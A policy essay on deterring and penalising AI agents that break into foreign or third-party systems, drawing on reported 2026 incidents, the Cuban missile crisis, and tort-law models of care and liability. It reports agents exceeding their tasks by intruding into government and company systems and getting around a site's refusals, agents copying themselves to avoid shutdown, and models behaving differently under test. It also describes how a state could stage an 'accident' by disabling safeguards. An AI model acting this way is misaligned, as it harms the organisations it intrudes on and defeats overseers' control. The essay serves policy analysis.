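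OpenAI's agents also misbehaved on American government websites over the summer. In one case they took freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online, which nobody had asked for. In another they found developer keys at the Department of Education but gathered only public data. OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and paused training of its latest models within hours, its second halt in three months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). DiMolfetta's *OpenAI says its advanced models may have gone after government websites* (2026) recalls that former officials had warned in August that autonomous agents might unintentionally intrude on government systems.

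Transluce, a laboratory that evaluates AI systems, separately found that agents that seemed to be OpenAI's had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI атаковали сайт Минобразования США* reported that Transluce also listed odd activity at the Justice and Commerce departments and on the websites of five states, and that it could not clearly trace some of this activity to OpenAI. An unidentified agent's actions can't be classed as deliberate, careless or unforeseen, because nobody knows whose decisions to examine.

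| Incident and likely grade | Who decided what | Who could have foreseen it | Who suffered | Time until notice | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, June: careless, narrowly | OpenAI ran an agent online with fewer safeguards, then waited four weeks to report | OpenAI, if it had noticed the attempt in May | Services Australia | 84 days | Government review and planned law, no penalty |
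| Hugging Face, July: careless | OpenAI staff let a test continue after an alert | OpenAI, from late May | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, OpenAI | About 10 days; the victim noticed first | Training pause, state subpoena |
| Anthropic's tests, from April: careless | Anthropic ran misconfigured tests | Anthropic | Three organizations | Public on 30 July | Public disclosure |
| Google's and Meta's models, from May: probably careless | Testers left a route to real systems | The testers | Three companies in Google's case | Unclear | Unclear |
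| US government websites, summer: careless | OpenAI let agents search the websites | OpenAI | No known loss of non-public data | Public on 25 September | Second training pause |
| Epoch AI, October: close to knowingly risked | Trajectory Labs told agents never to stop | Trajectory Labs | Epoch AI | Epoch AI noticed the activity itself | Both organizations published accounts |

### Attacks that people chose

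In November Google reported that Russian-speaking hackers had set up agents to find and exploit software flaws without human involvement. The hackers targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. Google thinks this was probably the first fully automated cyberattack, according to Інше ТВ's *У Google заявили про першу в історії повністю автоматизовану кібератаку* (2026). These agents worked as independently as the ones that attacked Hugging Face, but this time somebody had chosen to attack. An agent's autonomy is therefore a poor guide to whether a crossing was deliberate.

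In early October, Transluce warned Canada of an apparent attempt by an AI system to breach Library and Archives Canada. On 30 November, the Canadian government disclosed that attackers using AI tools had been inside its networks for weeks. They had breached a system that handles export permits, including permits for firearms, affecting 4,600 people or organizations and 125,000 documents, according to BetaKit's *AI-assisted cyberattack breached Canada’s military export system, government says*.

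No public evidence puts any of these attacks in the "ordered by a government" grade. The closest evidence comes from a campaign that forced the European Commission to shut down several applications in November. Help Net Security's *Canada warns public websites could go offline after detecting AI-enabled cyberattack* (2026) reported that the attackers used a freely available AI hacking tool that Microsoft has also seen used by hackers linked to China and North Korea. But anyone can download the tool, so its use does not show whether a government ordered the campaign.

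### Complaints to the company

The United States is the home state in nearly all the unintended cases, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are based there. As of early December 2026, there were no reports of any government making or threatening a claim against the United States over these cases. Albanese took his complaint to Altman, and Australia apparently didn't try to hold the United States legally responsible, though that doesn't settle whether it could have.

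The American government did not treat the incidents as something it had to answer for either. President Donald Trump agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to share information on AI dangers, but he told reporters afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

Governments may not always be this relaxed. None of the unintended crossings was a catastrophe, and the Australian one exposed some statistics. A government that responded to that with only a complaint to a chief executive might react very differently if an agent shut down its power grid. Most of the crossings also came from test or training runs, some with safeguards deliberately reduced. In one evaluation after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that its ordinary ChatGPT setup could cut a model's tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. This is reassuring about the products customers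 use, but less so about laboratories, where the newest models run first.

Australia responded through its own law and against companies. On 10 November Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, without releasing its findings. Marles had said in September that the incident raised questions about a possible breach of the law. HeadTopics reported in November that the agent had broken no current law and that OpenAI was not expected to face consequences. This is a little surprising because Australian law forbids computer intrusions. The federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. If the law has a gap, it seems to concern what a person must know. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they did not know the computer was "loaded".

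One option, described in Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, is a new offense of failure to prevent. It would apply to a company that develops an AI model that does harm, if the company took no reasonable steps to prevent that harm. The offense targets careless and knowingly risked crossings, and would not apply to a developer who took reasonable steps but did not foresee the harm.

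The government also plans a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, in a bill due in parliament in 2027, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The recommendation on reporting is only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), although newspapers reported that companies would have to disclose such incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament they would welcome a duty to report, and companies that report in time can expect some protection from penalties. The reporting deadline is still undecided.

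## Whether a threat can prevent a crossing that no government chose

Suppose that in May 2026 Australia had warned the United States that it would retaliate if an American AI agent broke into an Australian government website. There is no sign that any American official ordered the June break-in at the Medicare portal, or even knew about it, so it is hard to see which decision the warning would have changed. This is the basic argument against applying the red lines of international politics to the behavior of AI systems, and it is a good one, though it proves less than it seems to.

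### What a threat needs in order to work

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling separates brute force from coercion. Force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but coercion works by threatening to hurt, so its target must have something to lose and be able to act to keep it. Deterrence by punishment is a kind of coercion. Schelling compares it to two drivers at an intersection, each hoping that the other sees him, values his own car and is in control of it, and adds that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle."

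His chapter and later work on coercion suggest four conditions:

1. The addressee can choose whether to cross the line.
2. The addressee knows which behavior will bring the punishment and which will avert it.
3. The addressee believes the threat, and the punishment would cost more than complying.
4. The addressee can escape the punishment by complying.

A threat can be believable even if carrying it out would hurt the sender too. Schelling writes in *The Art of Commitment* that this harm need not make a critical difference as long as the other side believes the threat.

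The last of these conditions is assurance, which Altman and Powers (2022), in *When Redlines Fail*, applied to the Russian troops then massing on Ukraine's border. They opposed imposing sanctions in advance and wanted Washington to make clear that sanctions would be as heavy as possible if Russia invaded and as light as possible if it didn't.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument against threats has three premises:

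1. A threat of punishment prevents an event only by changing a choice that its addressee makes.
2. A government does not choose an unintended crossing.
3. None of the government's other choices makes the crossing more or less likely.

Threatening the government therefore cannot prevent an unintended crossing. This conclusion depends on premise 3, which the short version of the argument leaves out.

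Threats work only by influencing choices, and the apparent exceptions are uses of force. If a foreign state disables the data center from which an AI system is acting, the system stops whether or not anyone was afraid beforehand. Schelling draws the same distinction with prisons. A prison meant to confine criminals succeeds by holding many of them, while one meant to frighten people out of crime succeeds by holding few. Threatened sabotage of a rival's AI project would combine deterrence and force, since the threat could dissuade the rival and the sabotage itself could stop the project.

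The claim that governments do not choose unintended crossings is true by definition, but it treats a government as a single decision-maker. An outsider may also be unable to tell whether a given crossing was unintended.

Even when no government chooses a crossing, governments usually make other choices that change its odds. A home state can require developers to monitor agents during tests, send inspectors, and keep the agents of its own military laboratories off the internet. A government that fears punishment has a reason to choose the safer option in each case.

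This objection defeats the argument in its general form, but it doesn't make the threat a good one. A government can't tell from a warning against break-ins which of its many decisions about laboratories matters. Such a warning also weakens the fourth condition. Assad could be certain of avoiding punishment for using sarin by not using it, but a government that regulates its AI companies carefully can only make punishment less likely, because it will still be punished if an agent escapes. How much care the threat produces then depends on the size of the penalty and how burdensome the precautions are.

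When no government chose the crossing, the remedy is to threaten a penalty for an earlier choice that a government did make, such as leaving AI agents unmonitored during tests. A government told to "monitor every agent under test or lose access to our market" can be sure of escaping the penalty by complying. But this red line applies to the government's conduct rather than to the AI system's behavior.

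### The U-2 over Cuba

Governments crossed each other's lines without meaning to long before AI. The best-known day of such crossings is 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union had secretly put nuclear missiles in Cuba, and American U-2 spy planes were photographing the sites. On 23 October President John F. Kennedy approved a plan for responding to an attack on a U-2. If there was a clear indication of hostile action, his advisers expected to recommend immediate retaliation against the anti-aircraft missile site most likely responsible, according to the minutes of the National Security Council (1962). A second record of the discussion adds that eight attack aircraft stood ready to destroy such sites within two hours. The minutes do not mention telling Moscow, so this was more a plan for retaliation than a declared red line.

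Moscow had ordered its troops in Cuba not to fire unless the Americans attacked. In Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Harvard historian Serhii Plokhy uses the accounts of Soviet officers to explain why they fired anyway. Major Rudolf Anderson's U-2 had been over Cuba for more than an hour when unit commanders asked for permission to shoot it down. The Soviet commander, General Issa Pliev, had forbidden firing without his direct order, but he was ill and out of reach. His deputy for air defense, Stepan Grechko, feared that Washington would have the plane's photographs within hours, and decided to fire. "I guess we'll both answer for it," he told another general. Two missiles brought the plane down and killed Anderson.

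Kennedy first called it an escalation "by them". He struggled to reconcile it with the letters he had just received from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. His advisers had already wrongly guessed that morning that hardliners in Moscow had overruled Khrushchev, according to the JFK Library's podcast episode *Black Saturday* (2022), which is built around recordings of the meetings.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to retaliate at once, as agreed. Kennedy's adviser Ted Sorensen recalled forty years later that the president answered "not so fast". Kennedy wanted to "make certain who authorized that shot" and to see where his correspondence with Khrushchev would lead. He had asked his advisers to read from *The Guns of August*, Barbara Tuchman's history of how the European powers bungled into the First World War, and he was determined not to repeat their mistake with nuclear weapons.

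But Kennedy did not drop the threat. At nine that evening he said that if anyone fired on American planes the next day, the air force should destroy the anti-aircraft sites once he knew how the UN Secretary-General's talks with the Russians had gone. He also declined to approve a draft message to Khrushchev about the lost plane, according to the National Security Council's *Summary Record of the Ninth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962). Meanwhile his brother Robert secretly offered, through the Soviet ambassador, to remove American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev, alarmed that one of his officers had fired without permission, agreed the next day to dismantle the missiles in Cuba.

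Kennedy's restraint shows that an unordered crossing need not lead to war, but the case does not show that threats can prevent one. On prevention, it favors the argument against threats, because the shot was fired even though Moscow had already forbidden it. A stronger warning to Khrushchev might have made him tighten his control over the generals, but he already believed that shooting was a bad idea.

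Grechko's case also differs from the AI cases because he knew the order, expected to answer for breaking it, and chose to break it. A stern enough threat from his superiors might have stopped him, although Moscow's only recorded rebuke was to tell Pliev that he had been "too hasty". When OpenAI's agent got around the Medicare website's refusals, nobody had knowingly chosen to break a rule, expecting to answer for it.

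Another flight on the same day is a closer parallel. Charles Maultsby, a U-2 pilot on a routine mission from Alaska to the North Pole, made a navigational error and strayed over the Soviet Union. Soviet fighters took off to shoot him down, while American fighters armed with nuclear missiles went to bring him home. Neither Maultsby nor Kennedy had chosen the crossing, and Kennedy learned of the mission only afterwards. The National Security Archive (2022) quotes his comment that there is "always some SOB who doesn't get the word". But somebody had let a routine flight near Soviet airspace go ahead during the crisis, and a threat can influence that kind of earlier choice.

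### Running a risk on purpose

Schelling saw that a government could exploit the danger of such accidents, and called the method a "threat that leaves something to chance". As Pauly and McDermott explain in *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), a nuclear power cannot believably threaten all-out war against another, because carrying out the threat would be suicidal. But it can do things that make a war more likely without anyone deciding to start one. Schelling pictured two climbers chained together near the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to push the other off, but one can start dancing on the loose gravel until the other gives in. On this theory, Kennedy's naval quarantine of Cuba pressured Khrushchev because shots might be fired at sea, and the two U-2 incidents added to the impression that events were getting out of control.

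So uncontrolled events can help coerce a government, but they do it by getting the government to make a deliberate concession, such as withdrawing missiles. The pressure lasts only while an accident remains possible. A climber who is afraid of his partner's dancing can use a threat to deter it, because the partner chooses to dance, but no threat can affect the gravel. Similarly, if a government released dangerous agents onto open networks to make a rival anxious for a deal, the rival could respond with threats, as it would to any other hostile policy.

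This strategy works only if the danger recedes when the other side gives in, so an AI system would be a poor instrument for it. Kennedy could lift the quarantine. In a speech Schelling quotes, Shakespeare's Henry V tells the people of Harfleur to surrender while he still commands his soldiers. The offer is worth accepting only because Henry can still hold them back. No government could make that offer about an AI system that had already copied itself onto servers around the world.

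Pauly and McDermott think the usual reading of Schelling leaves out leaders' choices, as if an accident led to war by itself. The political scientist Robert Powell had argued that if leaders stay in control of escalation, nothing is left to chance. Pauly and McDermott reply that fear, anger and the wish for revenge make a leader's own choice uncertain, so chance and choice can coexist. Their point matters for AI because the home state usually still has decisions to make after a crossing. It can order the computers shut down, warn the victims and hand over records, or do none of this. A threat can influence those decisions even if it came too late to prevent the crossing.

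### Whom a threat could reach

A government has plenty to lose and can make rules for everyone on its territory. A threat could lead it to inspect laboratories before a crossing and to cooperate after one. The weakness of threatening a government is that it may not know a crossing is happening. OpenAI took about eight weeks to find the Medicare break-in in its own records, so the US government could hardly have intervened during the break-in.

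A developer has more direct control over its AI systems than a government does. OpenAI had monitoring software that it did not run on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack, and it might have done so if it had expected a heavy penalty. Foreign governments can threaten a developer through their courts and markets, provided the developer believes they will follow through. But executives can respond to such a threat only by acting on what they know, and by OpenAI's account, information about the agents' message board had not reached them.

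Schelling noticed that the bombing of London in 1940 also meant different things at different levels of decision. Londoners experienced the bombs as pure violence, while Churchill's government saw them as a source of inefficiency because they made people late for work. A fine that alarms a company's board may likewise mean little to the person on call when an alert comes in.

An individual engineer can stop a test within minutes, which no minister or chief executive is likely to do. The threat of prosecution might have changed the decision of 27 June, when OpenAI's staff saw an alert and let the test continue. But the threat would have to specify which alerts require a halt. An engineer who faces punishment for whatever the agents do, however careful he is, gains little from being careful and may avoid checking what they do. Even someone who expects punishment may act anyway. Grechko expected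 to answer for the shot but fired because letting the photographs get away seemed worse, and an engineer with a deadline could make the same kind of calculation.

The last possible target of a threat is the AI system itself. Schelling's unmanned vehicle could not register a threat, but today's agents are harder to classify because they can process a written rule and adjust what they do. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had noted that the attack was outside their task, so an agent can meet the condition of knowing the line, at least in the sense that the line appears in its reasoning.

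It is much less clear that an agent has anything to lose. The obvious penalties are shutdown and retraining. Many agents stop running when their task ends anyway, and shutting down one of the 1,200 agents in that test would not have deterred the rest unless they found out. Retraining may well improve later versions, but it does so by changing the system, and it works even if the system never anticipated it. In Schelling's terms, that is closer to force than to coercion.

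Threatening an AI system could also backfire, since some agents in the Fudan tests copied themselves when they found signs of a shutdown. The shutdown did not depend on what the agents did, so they had nothing to gain by complying. Schelling says that in such a case the prospect of certain death leaves the victim no choice. Researchers could test whether agents respond differently to a conditional warning that people will shut them down only if they copy themselves. A good result would still be hard to rely on, because models sometimes act differently when they identify a test. For now, threatening an AI system is at best an experiment in how to instruct it, and no government should base its security on such a threat.

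### Accident or attack

In practice, the threatening government would first have to find out whether the crossing was an accident, which this section has so far treated as known. Zilan Qian, a research scholar at the think tank GovAI, asked Channel 4 News in September 2026 what would happen if the next incident involved an American agent hacking a Chinese website, or the reverse. The two governments would need a way to convince each other that the agents had acted on their own. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing described the question the victim would face: "Is it really something wrong with the AI model or some deliberate action?" She thought distrust between the two countries made the question more dangerous.

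An accident can look like an attack, as happened more than once on 27 October 1962. Kennedy was appalled by Maultsby's flight because the Russians could have taken it for reconnaissance ahead of a bomber strike. At sea, American planes dropped flares to photograph a surfaced Soviet submarine. The crew thought they were under attack and went below to launch a nuclear torpedo. According to the JFK Library, an American sailor's apology for the planes helped calm the situation before anyone fired.

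The opposite deception is also possible, and AI agents make it easier. A government that wanted to hack a rival and deny it could give an agent an impossible task, switch off the safeguards and leave open a route to the target. It wouldn't have to forge records, because they would truthfully show that nobody had ordered an attack. The Trajectory Labs experiment in October inadvertently showed how little is needed to set this up.

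If governments excuse accidental crossings, attackers will claim that theirs were accidents. Retaliating against every crossing would make that excuse useless, but it could start a conflict over a software failure and would reduce what a government gains by being careful. A sensible compromise would be to demand a halt to the activity, access to the records and repair of the damage after every crossing, and to retaliate only when there is evidence that a government decided to attack.

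Evidence helps most if it is easy for an honest government to provide and hard for a dishonest one. Sam Altman's statement to the Australians that OpenAI's agents "took actions we did not intend" fails this test, because anyone can say it. Four things would count for more:

- **An early confession.** OpenAI reported a break-in that Australia might never have discovered. Spies seldom do this, but each week of delay makes the confession look more like a response to the risk of exposure.
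- **Records from the time.** The task that someone typed in, the agent's written reasoning and its commands would show how the intrusion developed. Because a developer could edit them later, it could deposit a digital fingerprint of each day's records with an outside body, which would reveal any subsequent change. This would not reveal records that it had left out from the start.
- **Targets that make no sense for an attacker.** The agents that attacked Hugging Face also broke into OpenAI's own systems and could read its security credentials. It is hard to think of a reason to order that.
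- **Costly cooperation afterwards.** The home state could stop the program, delete what the agents took, and let the victim's own experts question the staff. The METR investigation would not be enough here, since OpenAI could redact the report, and Beijing would have little reason to trust investigators whom an American company had let in.

To detect a staged accident, investigators would still have to find out who removed the safeguards and chose the task, and why. They should also give a government less benefit of the doubt with each repetition, and little if it claims that its agents twice entered the same ministry by accident.

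Whether a state believes that nobody ordered an attack also depends on who was hurt. ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident* describes a report by a Chinese state-directed outlet that accepted that no human had directly told the agents to attack. This was easy to accept calmly when one American company's agents had hacked another. The same outlet might have written very differently about an intrusion into a Chinese power company.

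Governments can do some of the groundwork before an incident. Ahead of the September summit between Trump and Xi, TNW's *The US plans to raise AI-directed cyberattacks with China, Nikkei reports* described the realistic goal of US-China talks as "somewhere to report an incident and be believed". A hotline provides somewhere to report, but being believed requires a history of reports that turned out to be true. The two governments were starting late. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, noted that they had held no official AI dialogue since May 2024. Laurie Chen reported for Reuters that Washington had floated the idea of American and Chinese laboratories sharing information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks. Routine sharing would give each side something to check later explanations against.

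Kennedy had no proof in 1962 that Grechko had acted against orders. It emerged from Soviet documents and recollections long after the crisis. Kennedy acted well because he waited, and a government can also wait after an AI incident. Agents may break into a network within minutes, but the victim can disconnect its computers at once and decide about retaliation later.

### What survives of the argument

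The argument holds for crossings that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, because fear of punishment would not have improved any earlier choice. A threat can then affect only the disclosure and the cleanup. The argument fails for crossings that people knowingly risk. They are already weighing the danger against the benefit of going ahead, so a credible penalty may deter them nearly as well as it deters a deliberate attack.

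Careless crossings, which probably include most of the incidents of 2026, fall in between. To prevent them, a threat has to make people look for a danger they have not noticed, which is more likely to work on developers than on a foreign government that learns of the event months later. "AI systems must not break into foreign computers" reasonably states what everyone wants, but the threat should attach to a decision someone can make, such as whether to test hacking agents with an open route to the internet. Threatening severe retaliation for the break-in itself could even make matters worse, because the people responsible for a runaway agent may be the only ones who know about it and would then have a strong reason to keep quiet.

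## Penalties as an incentive to take care

Carelessly crossing a red line is a kind of accident, and lawyers and economists have had a theory of accidents for more than fifty years. Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, set out much of it in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). Penalties can't prevent car crashes directly, because hardly anyone chooses to crash. But drivers choose how fast to go, and the prospect of paying for a crash can make them slow down. Calabresi wanted the law to minimize the combined cost of accidents and prevention, which means accepting some accidents when preventing them would cost more.

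US senators from both parties have begun to make the same argument about AI. Grande (2026) reported in *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* that they wanted civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models, arguing that this would give companies more incentive to combat attacks by rogue agents.

The theory was written for people and companies that answer to a court. A home state facing foreign threats usually doesn't answer to one, but it similarly has to decide how much to spend on preventing an unwanted outcome.

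### Strict liability and negligence

*Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) distinguishes two basic rules. Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for the harm, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the courts require.

In Shavell's simplest model, strict liability and negligence both lead people to take the right amount of care. Under strict liability, people pay for the harm they cause as well as for their care, so they choose the level of care that minimizes the total cost to society. Under negligence, they meet the required standard because falling short would cost them more.

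Under strict liability, a court needs to know only the size of the harm and who caused it. Under negligence, it must also establish how careful the injurer was and how careful they should have been. This is hard to do when most of the evidence is on the developer's own computers, as it was after the Hugging Face break-in.

Negligence and strict liability also differ in how they affect the amount of risky activity, a point Shavell traces to his earlier work. Suppose a company takes proper care every time it tests a hacking agent. Under negligence, it owes nothing if an agent escapes anyway, so liability gives it no reason to run fewer tests. Under strict liability, each additional test increases the damages it can expect to pay.

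American law already applies strict liability to a few unusually dangerous activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples, and thinks developing the most advanced AI should be treated the same way. AI law has mostly not gone that far. Since January 2026, a defendant in California can no longer argue that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. But according to Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense*, the defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable, and the law does not create strict liability.

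A New Jersey bill introduced in October 2026 would make chatbot providers pay for injuries to users even if the providers had taken all reasonable care, as the National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* explains. Neither house had passed it by late October. The bill covers only injuries to users, so it would not help most victims of the 2026 incidents. Services Australia, for example, was not using OpenAI's agent when the agent broke into its website.

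Negligence claims over AI agents will probably depend on what a competent developer does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues that developers, as experts, are likely to face a higher standard than ordinary users, and that industry practices such as outside audits are starting to set a baseline. A developer might blame a user who tricked the model into misbehaving, but that excuse was unavailable in the unintended crossings of 2026, since the developers or testers had set up the tasks themselves.

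### A state choosing how careful to be

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how much a penalty can achieve. A state has AI laboratories on its territory and spends an amount x on care, such as inspections and monitoring. The chance of a crossing is 0.1e^(-x), so it is 10% if the state spends nothing, and each unit of spending removes about 63% of the remaining risk.

If a crossing happens, the state suffers harm D itself. Other states hold it to account with probability q, and then it pays a penalty F. Its expected penalty after a crossing is therefore qF, and the total cost it wants to minimize is

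x + 0.1e^(-x)(D + qF).

Shavell's basic model has the same form: it adds the cost of care to the chance of an accident times the harm. The state spends on care until one more unit would reduce its expected loss by exactly one unit, which happens when 0.1e^(-x)(D + qF) = 1. The chance of a crossing is 0.1e^(-x), so at that point it equals 1/(D + qF). If D + qF is 10 or less, care costs more than it saves and the state spends nothing.

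Suppose a crossing does total harm of 100, with 20 falling on the state and 80 on foreigners. The last four rows of the table instead assume a catastrophe that does harm of 1,000 to the state itself.

| Case | Own harm D | Expected penalty qF | Care x | Chance of a crossing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 20 | 0 | 0.69 | 5% |
| Penalty of 40, imposed half the time | 20 | 20 | 1.39 | 2.5% |
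| State bears the full harm | 20 | 80 | 2.30 | 1% |
| Catastrophe, no penalty | 1,000 | 0 | 4.61 | 0.100% |
| Catastrophe, penalty as above | 1,000 | 20 | 4.62 | 0.098% |
| Catastrophe, risk badly underestimated, no penalty | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Catastrophe, risk badly underestimated, penalty as above | 1,000 | 20 | 0.02 | 9.8% |

The penalty works well for the ordinary crossing, halving its chance from 5% to 2.5%, even though no government ever decides to cross the line. Even a state that bears the full harm leaves a 1% chance of crossing, because halving that risk again would take 0.69 in additional care and prevent only 0.5 in expected harm.

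Only the product of q and F matters here, so a larger penalty can make up for a smaller chance of having to pay it. If it is penalized for only half its crossings, the penalty would have to be 160 for the state to bear the foreigners' 80 on average.

A negligence rule can achieve the same result with a much smaller penalty. Suppose other states punish a crossing only if the home state spent less than 2.3 on care, the amount that reduces the chance of a crossing to 1%. A penalty of about 50 is then enough to make the state meet the standard, because meeting it removes the penalty. Under strict liability, a penalty of 50 would reduce the chance only to 2.2%. But foreign governments would have to find out what the home state had actually spent and whether it had spent it sensibly.

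### Injurers who cannot pay

Penalties have less effect on someone who can't pay them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls a party judgment-proof if it can't pay the full amount for which it is liable. A person with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because they can't lose more than they have. In another of Shavell's examples, an electric company with $100 million in assets might spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses. Under strict liability, a party with few enough assets takes no care at all. A negligence rule works somewhat better, because a party whose assets fall a little short of the possible harm can still find it worthwhile to meet the standard of care.

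Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, separate the problem of judgment-proof injurers from that of injurers who are never brought to court. In the model, the first group has a low F and the second a low q. The remedy for a low F is insurance or a richer party who shares the liability, while a low q requires better investigators.

Some AI companies are plainly judgment-proof. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the problem acute among companies that sell legal help from AI, many of which are young and have little money. The largest developers are harder to assess. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asked whether they could survive a $20 billion liability, which he takes to be roughly the most commercial insurers could cover. He thought Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could, and that start-ups such as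 Mistral and Cohere probably could not. OpenAI and Anthropic might have raised the money from investors, or the investors might have pulled out. Both companies have grown enormously since he wrote, so a $20 billion liability now looks less likely to ruin them, but a catastrophe could cost far more.

Compulsory insurance is the usual remedy, but it can easily backfire. In Shavell's model, full insurance leads to the right amount of care if insurers can observe care and charge careless customers more. If insurers can't observe care, their customers take none, because the insurer pays for the accident. *Acting with AI* (2026) applies this warning to AI agents and proposes tying liability to checks that an agent operates within its limits.

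Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can do such checks well. Cyber insurers have mostly relied on questionnaires and set premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so companies that improved their security often saved nothing. Trout is more hopeful. He would require the few largest developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialized insurer that they jointly own, which would have good reason to inspect them. He works for an AI insurer, so he may have an interest in the proposal, but he acknowledges that an ordinary insurance mandate would be worse. He says policies now almost always exclude failures of critical infrastructure, so a company whose agent shut down a power grid would probably not be covered.

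States rarely go bankrupt over a penalty, but a powerful one can refuse to pay. Its F is then the most that other states can and will impose on it, which may be well below the harm it caused.

### Catastrophes

A state that would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe already has a strong incentive to be careful. Without any penalty, it reduces the chance of one to 0.100%. An expected penalty of 20 lowers that to 0.098%, which is hardly enough to justify a diplomatic dispute.

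The result is very different if the government underestimates the danger. Suppose it believes that the chance of a catastrophe without any care is 0.1%, when the true figure is still 10%. It calculates an expected loss of 0.1% of 1,000, or 1, and concludes that even the first bit of care would save no more than it costs. So without a penalty it spends nothing, and the true chance stays at 10%. The penalty lowers that chance only to 9.8%. To make this government as careful as a well-informed one, the expected penalty would have to be 99,000, which is 99 times the damage the catastrophe would do to it.

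Persuasion is a far easier way to get the government to take care. If the same government came to think there was even a one-in-ten chance that the pessimists were right about the starting risk, it would spend enough to lower the true chance of catastrophe from 10% to about 0.9%. So for catastrophes, a government's beliefs about the risk matter more than how severely others would punish it.

The example combines a huge loss with a small penalty, so one could reasonably object that the numbers guarantee this conclusion. Other states would halve the well-informed state's risk if they could credibly threaten an expected penalty of 1,000. But estimates of AI risk differ by much more than a factor of two, and in the model, underestimating the starting risk tenfold makes the remaining risk ten times larger, as long as the state still spends something.

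A better objection is that a catastrophe would also harm other countries. If the whole world stood to lose 10,000, the ideal risk of catastrophe for the world would be 0.01%, a tenth of what the state would choose for itself. In theory, an expected penalty of 9,000 would lead the state to choose 0.01%, but a state that has just lost 1,000 may have little left to lose, and the governments meant to punish it would be dealing with the disaster too.

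A company reaches this limit much sooner. Suppose a developer worth 100 could cause a catastrophe that costs others 1,000. It can lose only 100, so for a gain of 1 it would accept a 1% chance of the catastrophe, when the harm justifies accepting only 0.1%. A bigger fine wouldn't change this. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to pay for. He therefore wants courts to add punitive damages in smaller cases, where companies can pay, so that they pay in advance for the risk of a disaster.

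This is clever, but it depends on the small accidents having the same causes as the large ones. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* concedes that companies might learn to eliminate the small accidents that serve as warnings without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. It proposes making damages heaviest where preventing the small accident would also reduce the large risk. A court would need to know a good deal about AI to identify those cases.

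Legal scholars disagree about how much AI governance should rely on liability. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) argues against Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see liability mostly as a way to fill gaps until regulation is in place. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball goes further and asks whether liability should have any role in governing the development of the most advanced systems. Ball is mainly concerned with cases where customers misuse a model and a jury would have to decide how much the developer should have done to stop them. His doubts carry less weight when a developer's own agent attacks a stranger during a test.

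### Hiding a crossing

The penalty also affects whether a government reports a crossing after it happens. Suppose the penalty is 40 and a hidden crossing is discovered half the time. With no extra penalty for hiding, a government that hides the crossing faces an average penalty of 20, compared with 40 if it reports. Hiding is therefore better for the government unless the extra penalty for being caught hiding exceeds 40.

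This matches a general rule in Shavell's 2005 survey. If an injurer might escape liability, the penalty should equal the harm divided by the chance of having to pay, here 40 divided by one half, or 80. He would reserve such penalties for people who can hide what they did, such as a firm that dumps toxic waste at night.

When hiding is easy, the extra penalty has to be very large. If nine crossings in ten stay hidden, it must exceed 360. Hiding may have been this easy in the Medicare break-in, which became known only through OpenAI's own email. Doubling the basic penalty doubles the extra penalty needed, and at some point the offender can't or won't pay.

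Leniency toward governments that report is probably the better approach. Suppose a government faces a penalty of 15 if it reports promptly and 40 if it is caught hiding a crossing. With even odds of getting caught, hiding carries an expected penalty of 20, so reporting is the better choice. Governments take a little less care beforehand, because the expected penalty for a crossing falls from 20 to 15, and the chance of a crossing rises from 2.5% to 2.9%. But other states hear about the crossings that occur while they can still disconnect their computers. Australia's plan to protect companies that report in time follows the same reasoning.

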